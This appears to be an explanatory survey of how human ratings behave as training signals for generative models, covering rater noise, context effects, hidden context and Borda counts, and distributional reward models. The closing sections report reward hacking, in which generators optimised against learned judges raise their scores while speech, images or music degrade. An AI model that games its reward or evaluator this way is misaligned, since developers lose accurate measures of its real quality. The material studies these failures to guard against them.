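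The mix of systems in a test also affects which differences it detects. In the collection of 187 speech systems, the original ratings showed significant differences between only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11. When Cooper and Yamagishi tested those 11 on their own, 25 pairs differed significantly, although the number of ratings per system rose only from 304 to 384. A narrow test makes small differences easier to detect, but its scores are not comparable with those from the wider test.

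Finally, a developer can give more weight to careful raters. The best weight for each is $1/s^2$, where $s$ is that rater's typical error. Suppose two raters have an error of 0.5 and six have an error of 1.5. The plain mean of their eight scores has a standard error of 0.47, and the weighted mean has one of 0.31. Matching that with a plain mean would take more than twice as many raters. But $s$ is hard to estimate. Developers usually estimate it from how far a rater's scores lie from everyone else's, which can't distinguish a person with unusual but consistent taste from a careless one.

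## Why is a human score not a fixed reward function?

Apart from random error, a score can change systematically with the circumstances in which people give it, and more ratings don't remove such a change. Write a rating of output $x$ in circumstances $c$ as

$$\text{rating} = s(x) + h(x,c) + e,$$

where $e$ is random error and $h$ is a shift common to all ratings given in those circumstances.

Shifts in human scores harm training mainly when they differ between outputs or between stages of training, since most training methods ignore a constant added to every score. Researchers have found such uneven shifts when they changed the other outputs in a test, the recent behaviour of the system being trained, the mix of raters, or the question.

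### The other outputs in the test

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the clips are, a tendency called *range-equalizing bias*. Cooper and Yamagishi measured it by repeating a listening test with fewer and fewer speech systems. They started from 187 systems, including some natural recordings, that listeners had already rated together. They had new listeners rate roughly the better half, and kept halving the set this way until 11 systems were left. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one test.

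| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest drop in a system's score | Rank correlation, top 11 systems | Rank correlation, their individual clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The drops and correlations compare each new test with the original one. No clip from the top 11 systems received a 1 in the original test, but listeners gave many 1s when they heard only those 11. The range of scores widened mostly downwards, and the largest rise for any system was 0.15 points, for the recordings of a professional audiobook reader. Listeners still chose the high scores more often than the low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

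Stricter listeners could explain some of the drops, but they would presumably have marked down the best systems too. Some systems may also have reached the top 11 through lucky ratings, but with 304 original ratings per system, luck should account for only a tenth or two of a point. The exact figure of 1.28 is uncertain, though. It belongs to a 2011 synthesiser that also had the largest drop in the test of 23 systems, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original score was unreliable.

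The low rank correlation of 0.31 probably reflects an uncertain original ranking at least as much as any effect of context. Shuffling the 11 systems at random would produce a correlation at least that high about 18% of the time, and the paper's figures imply that about 21 of the 55 pairs changed order. But most of the pairs had been too close to call in the original test, and the two that differed significantly kept their order.

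Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a re-test in which listeners rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern neural synthesisers. The old systems' recordings had not changed and their order stayed the same, but their scores fell by a full point. The difference between two of them was no longer significant, apparently because listeners who also heard better systems rated these two closer together, near the bottom of the scale. Something similar may have happened to Tacotron 2, a neural synthesiser. Its published mean opinion score was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, though these tests also differed in their listeners, sentences and training data.

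### A generator that changes its own comparison set

In these experiments the researchers chose which systems the listeners heard. When a generator trains on fresh ratings, its own progress changes the clips that listeners hear. In an extreme case, listeners would always give the worst clip in a batch a 1 and the best a 5. Suppose the first batch contains vowel clips with true qualities from 1 to 3, and after some training the second batch contains qualities from 3 to 5. A clip of quality 3 would then get a 5 in the first batch and a 1 in the second.

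| True quality | Score in the first batch | Score in the second batch | Average in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | – | 5 | 5 |

A reward model trained on both batches would give qualities 2, 3 and 4 the same score. The average score would be 3 in both batches, so a developer tracking it would conclude that training had achieved nothing. Real listeners stretch the scale only part of the way, so the distortion would be smaller. Cooper and Yamagishi didn't train a generator, so their results don't show how large this effect would be in a real training run.

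Within one batch the order is correct, so a method that uses only fresh ratings would still move in the right direction, but how strongly the ratings affect training would change. The listeners in this example turn each unit of quality into two points of score, and under a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the scale stretches as the generator's outputs become more alike, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward even though $\beta$ stays the same.

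HumanDiffusion, which samples vowels in proportion to their naturalness, is also sensitive to the level of the ratings because it follows the slope of $\log D$. If listeners rate two neighbouring vowels 0.8 and 0.7 when they hear them among poor ones, the slope between them is $\log(0.8/0.7) = 0.13$. If they rate the same vowels 0.5 and 0.4 among good ones, the slope is 0.22. The steeper slope would concentrate the samples more tightly around the peak, and people would appear to accept a narrower range of vowels.

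### Feedback that depends on the learner

A person teaching a system may judge each action against what the system usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from severe punishment (−50) to generous praise (50).

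The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed its first two walks to match. The bad dog went straight through the green squares, the alright one avoided them but took a detour, and the good one took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk every dog behaved like the alright one, so all the trainers judged the same first step from the same square.

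| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen worse praised the same step that the others criticized. Tiredness could explain the earlier finding that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, but it can't easily explain a difference between praise and criticism.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this feedback resembles the *advantage function* from reinforcement learning,

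$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the learner can expect from situation $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then behaves as usual. The advantage is the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. For a generator that makes one vowel at a time, this is the vowel's score minus the generator's average score. A vowel that scores 0.6 for naturalness has an advantage of +0.2 when the generator averages 0.4, and −0.2 once the average has risen to 0.8.

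The advantage doesn't fully match the trainers' scores. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet trainers gave the alright dog −18.3 for doing what it had done twice before. They may have compared its behaviour partly with its past and partly with what they wanted. They may also have lost patience, because the walks were fixed in advance and the dog hadn't changed after two rounds of criticism.

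How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the feedback. An earlier method called TAMER treats it as a sample of a fixed reward function. If people praise a good action less and less as the learner masters it, TAMER concludes that the action has lost value and can unlearn it, as MacGlashan and colleagues saw with a robot. Their own method, COACH, uses each piece of feedback $f$ once, as the advantage in a policy gradient step:

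$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Policy gradients already tolerate a constant shift of this kind. Researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of the method converges if the feedback equals the current policy's advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies COACH to neural networks but limits feedback to −1, 0 or 1, so a trainer can no longer signal how large an improvement is.

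Stored feedback is riskier, because a reward model trained on it later has no information about how the learner was behaving at the time. Side-by-side comparisons largely avoid the problem, because the rater judges both outputs against the same expectations. The effect is probably strongest when one person follows a single system through its training. A crowdworker who hears a few isolated vowels has little idea what the generator produced earlier.

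### Regret instead of reward

People who compare two pieces of behaviour may also look beyond what happened in each piece. Most reward learning for robots and games assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip and prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters respond to *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions always have the same result, then for a clip that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$,

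$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*$ is the best total still achievable from a situation.

Suppose a walker is four steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step, so the best possible total is −4. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between raters. After two steps forward, the best remaining total is −2, and the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. After two steps back, the best remaining total is −6, and the regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the logistic function, which gives a 98% chance that a rater prefers the first clip.

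Unlimited preferences based on regret provably identify a reward function whose best behaviour is correct, whereas preferences based on summed reward sometimes don't. In a grid world with human raters, the regret model also predicted people's choices better, and the policies trained with it tended to suit people better. The regret model assumes that raters recognise good play, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

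Regret compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour, so it doesn't change as the learner improves. If raters judge by regret, a reward model that assumes they judge by summed reward may learn the wrong rewards. The two models agree when raters compare finished outputs that start from the same point, so the difference matters little for complete pictures or vowels. It matters much more when raters judge fragments, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement.

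### Pooling different raters

Most datasets mix the answers of many people and don't tell the reward model who gave which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. It can be a rater's identity, the instructions that rater followed, or even the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the average share of comparisons it wins. (The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a network that can fit any scores.)

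A Borda count can choose a different winner from an average of people's scores. Suppose ten listeners have these opinions of three voices, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Voice A | Voice B | Voice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six listeners | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Four listeners | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 70% | 0% |

Voice B has by far the highest average rating, but the reward model ranks voice A first because A wins more of its comparisons. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, or 80% overall. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, or 70% overall. A generator trained on this reward model would learn a voice that four people in ten dislike, because the other six like it slightly better than B.

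The comparisons can't show that this is a mistake. If the four listeners had given B only a 3, their answers to every comparison would have been the same, but A would have had the higher average (5.0 against 4.8). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The result also depends on the third voice. If the four listeners liked C better than A, A would win only 60% of its comparisons with C and 60% overall. B would come first with 70%, although nobody had changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The choice of outputs to compare can therefore decide which group of raters gets its way. The four listeners also have a reason to lie, since they can get B chosen by claiming to prefer C to A. Voting theorists have long known this weakness of the Borda count.

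Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to omit information that a minority badly needs. Conversely, a few raters with extreme views could dominate an average, whereas the Borda count would limit their influence.

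They also simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered $a$ is worth $a$ to everyone if $a$ is below 0.8. Above 0.8, it is worth $2a$ to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option numbered 1 equal to an option that everyone values at 0.45, even though option 1 has the highest average value.

The two rules rank outputs in the same order when each output's score varies around its average in the same random way, as with simple rater noise. They can rank them differently when raters are divided about some outputs and agree about others.

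### Preferences that go in circles

Pooled preferences can be *intransitive*, which means that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a third of listeners rank three voices A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each listener is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three voices have the same Borda count, so a reward model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. Each prediction is off by 17 percentage points, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the error.

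A single rater can also have circular preferences that no hidden score can reproduce, such as preferring A to B for its clarity, B to C for its warmth and C to A for its accent.

### Disagreement that belongs to the person

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake. One way to check is to see whether a rater's earlier answers help predict their later ones better than other people's answers do. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used a diffusion model to make digits that lie between two classes, for instance by steering one classifier towards "3" and another towards "7", and asked people which number they saw.

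The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 154 who failed attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, or about six per image. They trained networks to predict these answers. A network tuned to the whole group was about 20 percentage points more accurate than one trained on ordinary digits. Tuning it further to one person's few hundred answers raised accuracy on that person's held-out images by about 5 points, and improved it for 241 of 246 people.

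In a second experiment, the researchers made new digits to make 18 chosen pairs of people disagree. The share of images on which the two people picked different target digits was only 3 points higher than in the general set. When they did disagree, the share in which each person saw the intended digit was 12 points higher. The networks could not have exploited pure noise, so part of the disagreement must be stable. The 5 points are hard to apply to other tasks because the researchers chose these images for their ambiguity and asked people what they saw rather than what they liked.

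### What raters are asked and shown

Earlier listening studies, reviewed by Cooper and Yamagishi, found that the wording of the instructions and the surrounding material both affect scores. The same clip can score differently when listeners hear it alone, in a paragraph or in a dialogue, and the scores from these settings don't always correlate. Knox and colleagues suspect that an interface can influence whether people judge how good a decision was or how well it happened to turn out.

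A reward model may also be given less information than the raters had. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a text-to-image reward model. Annotators score each picture for realism, looks, physical plausibility and match to the prompt, using a written guide that defines five levels for each quality, with 15 to 20 example pictures per level. They then compare pictures of the same prompt that were given the same level, and raise or lower the scores of those they can tell apart by half a point.

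A picture that starts at 4 can therefore end at 3.5 beside a slightly better rival and at 4.5 beside a slightly worse one. The reward model's input contains one picture and its prompt, but not the rivals or the guide, whose example pictures alone would take up about 307,000 tokens. Without that context, the half-point changes look partly like noise. Jin and colleagues therefore also train the model on the score gap between two pictures for the same prompt, which restores some of what the annotators saw.

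### When rankings survive

One objection is that training needs only the order of the outputs, which is more stable than their scores. The re-tested Blizzard systems scored a point lower but kept their ranking. Both significant differences among the top 11 systems in Cooper and Yamagishi's collection held through every change of test. DPO uses only which output won, and many policy gradient methods rescale the scores within each batch, so a uniform shift or stretch of the scores does not affect them.

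This defence works well for outputs of clearly different quality within one session. It is weaker near the top of the scale, where a successful generator ends up, because the differences there are small and the rankings in the listening tests were least stable. Training also needs to rank individual outputs rather than whole systems. For individual clips from the top 11 systems, the rank correlation between the smallest test and the original was only 0.16, although much of the disagreement is random error from having about ten ratings per clip.

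A correct ranking is also not enough when training has to trade one goal against another. HumanACGAN, for example, adds a gradient for naturalness to a gradient for sounding like the requested vowel. If the comparison set stretches one of the scales, the balance between the two gradients changes even though both rankings stay correct. When groups of raters have different tastes, the ranking itself depends on who took part and which outputs they compared.

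### Anchors, comparisons and fresh ratings

Speech researchers often add *anchors*, fixed clips of known quality that every listener hears, to give the scale reference points. Anchors don't fix the scale completely. Cooper and Yamagishi cite experiments with MUSHRA, a test format with a reference recording and low-quality anchors, in which scores still changed with the proportion of good and bad clips among the other recordings.

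Anchors can also link one round of ratings to the next. Suppose two anchors scored 4.5 and 3.5 in an early round and 3.5 and 1.5 in a later one. The scale has stretched by a factor of 2, so a new clip that scores 2.5 in the later round would have scored 4 in the earlier one. This correction assumes that the scale stretches evenly. It could not have recovered the difference that vanished at the bottom of the scale in the Blizzard re-test.

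Pairwise questions remove the rating scale. Cooper and Yamagishi call them an extreme case of narrowing the test, since each rater hears only two systems. But pooling the answers still produces a Borda count, and the pooled preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Collecting new ratings of the current generator's outputs keeps the feedback relevant to what it now produces. If developers add these ratings to the old ones without linking the two sets, the pooled data can be worse than the new ratings alone, as in the example of the two batches. Collecting new ratings also doesn't resolve disagreements between raters.

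### Separate raters or no score at all

If raters differ in stable ways, a developer can train one reward model per rater or per group. The digit experiment suggests that a few hundred answers per person are enough for a modest gain when each person's model builds on a shared one. The developer must know who gave each answer and choose whose reward model a shared generator should follow. If a voice or picture is made for one user, the developer can use that user's model.

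Another option is to define the goal by preferences and drop the score. Let $P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$ be the chance that a random rater prefers a random output of generator $\pi$ to one of generator $\pi'$. The aim is the generator that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

With the three voices that beat one another in a circle, the solution is to produce each voice a third of the time, which wins half of all comparisons against any rival. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time whatever listeners say about C, so the solution is always to produce A, and lying about C no longer helps. But four people in ten still get a voice they dislike, because the objective ignores how strong their preferences are. The objective also requires reliable comparisons between the current generator and its rivals, and those can depend on context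 as much as any other ratings.

### Predicting a distribution of ratings

A reward model can instead predict how ratings of an output are spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one that gives each output $x$ a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma(A)^2+\sigma(B)^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each output. A large $\sigma$ marks outputs for which hidden context matters. The proof that comparisons don't fully reveal the strength of preferences still applies, so the method makes up for the missing information by assuming a shape for the distribution.

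The researchers tested the method on a set of chatbot comparisons in which half the raters' answers concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The model attributed 0.89 of the variation to the answers themselves in the helpfulness data, 0.77 in the harmlessness data and only 0.53 in the mixture, a sign that the mixed data lacked information about what affected the ratings. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A second version, which predicts a probability for each of several score levels, did so 32.1% of the time when answers were compared by their mean score, and 13.4% when they were compared by the very low end of the distribution. The improvement therefore came from the cautious choice of score and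 not from predicting a distribution alone. Accuracy on helpfulness was two points below that of the ordinary model.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Diffusion Reward Models* that a normal distribution has one peak, while raters can split into groups with different views. In a dataset with repeated ratings of chatbot answers from 0 to 4, 28% of the answers had helpfulness scores in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high scores. Random error would produce some of these splits but is unlikely to explain them all, because raters in a second dataset agreed completely on 87% of questions about harmlessness while often taking opposite sides on helpfulness.

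The reward model uses a small diffusion network to generate 32 possible scores for each answer. For helpfulness, these scores were closer to the real ratings than a single overall distribution applied to every answer (a distance of 0.80 versus 1.03). For correctness, the overall distribution was closer on two of the three measures. The model produced score distributions with several peaks for 63% of the answers that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which people roughly agreed.

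A language model trained with the method as its reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 73.6 and 71.5 obtained with two ordinary reward models. Penalising answers with widely spread scores improved selection from 32 candidates by only 0.16 points. The distribution was more useful for finding doubtful cases, as setting aside the most uncertain 30% of helpfulness comparisons raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. All these tests used text, so they don't show how well the method would work for images or sound.

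Z-Reward also predicts a distribution over score levels, but most of its training pictures have only one final score. The spread therefore represents the model's own uncertainty and was not trained to match the votes of several raters. A large model reasons about each picture before scoring it, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the large model's score distributions without the reasoning. The smaller model picked the picture people preferred in 88.6% of test pairs, compared with 74.6% for the same network trained directly on the scores.

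Jin and colleagues then trained an image generator by backpropagating through the smaller model. On 400 prompts, annotators preferred the new generator to the original more often than the reverse, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. This large improvement shows that the reward works, but it doesn't show whether predicting a distribution helped, because the training used only the mean of each predicted distribution and the comparison didn't include a generator trained on an ordinary reward model.

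*Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between matching the raters' votes and predicting the majority. The team collected about 10 opinions on the emotion, warmth and confidence of each of 3,000 spoken replies. They then trained a speech model to label these qualities by sampling 16 answers per reply and rewarding each one. Under one scheme, an answer's reward was the share of listeners who had given the same label. If 60% heard a voice as warm and 30% as moderate, the model got the most reward by always answering "warm".

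Another scheme divided the share of listeners who chose a label by how often the model gave that label. If 60% of listeners chose "warm" and 30% chose "moderate", while the model answered "warm" 90% of the time and "moderate" 10%, the reward was 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for "warm" and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for "moderate". This pushed the model towards the listeners' proportions.

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
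| Rewarded by share of listeners | 77.8% | 47.6 |
| Rewarded for matching proportions | 69.6% | 50.1 |
| One listener against the others | 60.8% | 43.5 |

Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Matching the proportions made the model better at rare labels and worse at the usual answer. Both measures treat the majority's label as correct, so neither directly tests whether the model reproduces the spread of opinion. Jiang and colleagues didn't use the model to train a generator.

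Even these votes have some hidden context. Listeners heard each reply next to another version of it, and the 10 opinions combine about five from each of two pairings. For example, listeners judged a cloned voice beside the real speaker in one pairing and beside a voice designed by a synthesiser in the other. If the other voice affected how warm the clone sounded, the model learned to reproduce disagreement between listeners that came partly from the test.

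## What happens when a generator is optimised hard against its judge?

A judge with small errors can still improve a generator for a while. If training continues, the judge's score often keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. This is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. It happens because training favours outputs that the judge scores too highly, so the judge's errors don't average out as they would over a random sample.

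### Choosing the best of many

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose the outputs' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an unrelated error with the same distribution. The error averages zero for a random output but more than zero for the selected one, which probably scored highest partly because of a positive error.

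| Candidates | Predicted score | True score | Predicted, with a rare flaw | True, with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −1.05 |

With bell-shaped errors, half of the predicted gain is always error, but the true score still rises. If $X$ is the true score and $Z$ the error, the real share of the gain is

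$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The last two columns add a flaw to the reward model. One output in 1,000 has a true score of −3, but the reward model gives it 8. Only about one test pair in 500 would contain such an output, so the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs would barely change. But a batch of 1,000 candidates contains at least one such output 63% of the time, and the program then picks one.

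### The rise and fall of the true score

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of text responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the large model's score.

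The true score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the force that bends the curve down. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The best-of-n curve also passed a real test of prediction, because the researchers chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$.

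Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The labels contained no random error, so the decline came entirely from what the small models had failed to learn. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to outputs unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn to favour longer answers because they were better in its training data, and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

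They found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a generator may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ and the developer has $M$ comparisons, they prove for a simplified model that the gain in true score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores and $p$ is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and no use of the data can do better on average than picking the best of them.

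A test of the formula used a judge of 70 billion parameters in place of people. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random error had changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, it rises by only 40% over that range, for 500 times as many comparisons. The formula also suggests that each doubling of the data justifies letting the generator move further, by about 0.7 in KL divergence.

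Aouad and colleagues only reselected or reweighted the outputs of a fixed generator. They also used the true scores to find the best stopping point, which a developer can't do. In both studies, a network stood in for the human rater, and its mistakes may resemble those of the reward models more than a person's would.

### Saturated colours and extra limbs

Image generators optimised hard against a judge usually converge on a single style, lose variety, and produce vivid pictures that match the prompt poorly. Lamba and colleagues also describe the reverse trade-off, where training for a closer match to the prompt reduces image quality or variety.

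Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on several rewards. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences, raised the HPS score and an aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well and became oversaturated. The scores collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on an object detector led to simple pictures with the requested object in the centre. Under every reward, some pictures had duplicated limbs or objects that merged into one another.

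The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the image without the fault higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 66%, and the aesthetics predictor in only 42%, which is probably worse than guessing.

Training against a reward model that can't detect a fault won't remove the fault, but that doesn't prove that training caused it. Scores from a detector that Hong and colleagues built for these faults did not meaningfully improve during training on the existing rewards, which could happen if the faults had been there from the start. On a benchmark called WISE, the HPS-trained generator scored higher than the original for realism (0.45 against 0.36). The results fit a rise in quality followed by a fall better than they fit steady damage.

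### Speech that only the predictor likes

In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained one speech synthesiser on several automatic quality scores in turn. They judged the results with UTMOS, a mean opinion score predictor that no run had optimised, and with 300 comparisons by 30 listeners. They converted the listeners' choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with margins of about 100 points.

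| Reward | UTMOS | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original synthesiser) | 4.51 | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 |
| DNSMOS | 4.41 | 2010 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 |
| Equal mix of three signals | 4.56 | 2125 |

Training on SCOREQ raised its score almost to the maximum while the speech degenerated into padding. The speech's Elo rating fell by 423 points, which on the usual scale means listeners would prefer the original about 92% of the time. SCOREQ's accuracy on a test set did not show whether it was safe to use as a reward. It had been the most accurate predictor on older synthesisers with audible faults, where it picked the clip people preferred in 91% of pairs.

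None of the rewards clearly improved the speech. On clean clips from four commercial synthesisers, the best predictor agreed with listeners only 53% of the time. The reason may be that as a generator improves, its outputs differ less in true quality, so more of any further gain in reward comes from the predictor's errors. By the formula for the real share of a gain, that share falls from 50% to 8% if the standard deviation of true quality shrinks from 1 to 0.3 while that of the errors stays at 1.

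*How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) measured how easily a program can raise a predictor's score without improving the speech. A small network was trained to alter clips slightly, and it succeeded on a clip if the predicted score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. The success rate was 90% against the predictor NISQA, 21% against SSL-MOS, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS. The alterations were mild and nobody listened to the results, so these figures describe weaknesses in the predictors rather than audible damage.

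Five networks that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on between 0% and 38% of clips against the same fixed predictor. So a single training run that goes well, such as the one with Distill-MOS, is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Alavi and Williamson also used SSL-MOS to train a network that removes noise from speech. Its reward rose by 0.26, but PESQ, a standard measure that compares speech with a clean original, fell by 0.23. NISQA and UTMOS rose as well, so a developer who checked only those two would have missed the problem. For this reason, *RRPO* (2025), which presents a method for making reward models for emotional speech harder to exploit, treats listeners' ratings as the main test.

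### DRAGON's two music generators

In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) compared automatic and human judgements of the same music generator. They trained an aesthetics model on 2,301 ratings of 1,676 generated clips, then trained one version of the generator to score higher on that model.

The second version used no human ratings. Its reward was the *Fréchet audio distance* between each song and a collection of human-made music. To calculate it, a program cuts the song into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers. If each piece gave just one number, the distance would be

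$$(m-m_{\text{ref}})^2+(s-s_{\text{ref}})^2,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the song, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are those for the collection.

| Training reward | Wins over the original, by the aesthetics model | Wins over the original, by 21 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics model | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Distance from human-made music | 78.3% | 61.0% |

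Each figure from the human raters is based on 420 comparisons and has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Both versions therefore improved on the original, but the raters' results don't show which was better.

Some of the gap between the aesthetics model and the raters has causes other than over-optimisation. Any rise in the model's score counts as a win, whereas people often choose the worse of two similar clips. If every new clip were truly better by 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect judge would prefer the new clip every time, and people would prefer it 62% of the time. The raters also heard only 5-second extracts, from only some of the prompts, whereas the generator made 32-second pieces. Comparing the two versions' gaps (25 points against 17) is more informative, because both versions had the same test. The difference fits Bai and colleagues' explanation that the first version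 had partly overfitted to the aesthetics model, though the evidence is modest.

Rewarding each song for being closer to the reference collection also made the songs more alike. On average, a diversity measure called the Vendi score fell by 17.7% with this reward, but by only 3.2% when the reward compared whole batches of songs with the collection. However, one generator trained with a batch reward beat the original in 83.2% of resampled batches on the distance it was trained to reduce, but in none of them when a different network converted the same music into numbers.

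### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL limit restricts how often a generator can produce flaws that are rare in the reference model. If the reference model makes a flawed output once in 1,000 tries, a generator limited to a KL divergence of 1 can make it at most 22% of the time. Making it every time would take a divergence of 6.9. However, most developers use a penalty rather than a fixed limit, and a large enough false reward can outweigh a penalty.

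Adding a penalty did not help the synthesiser that Asonitis and colleagues trained on SCOREQ. Its UTMOS score still fell to 1.23, compared with 1.26 without the penalty. They report only one penalty strength, so a stronger one might have worked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the generator stop moving sooner, which had the same effect as early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

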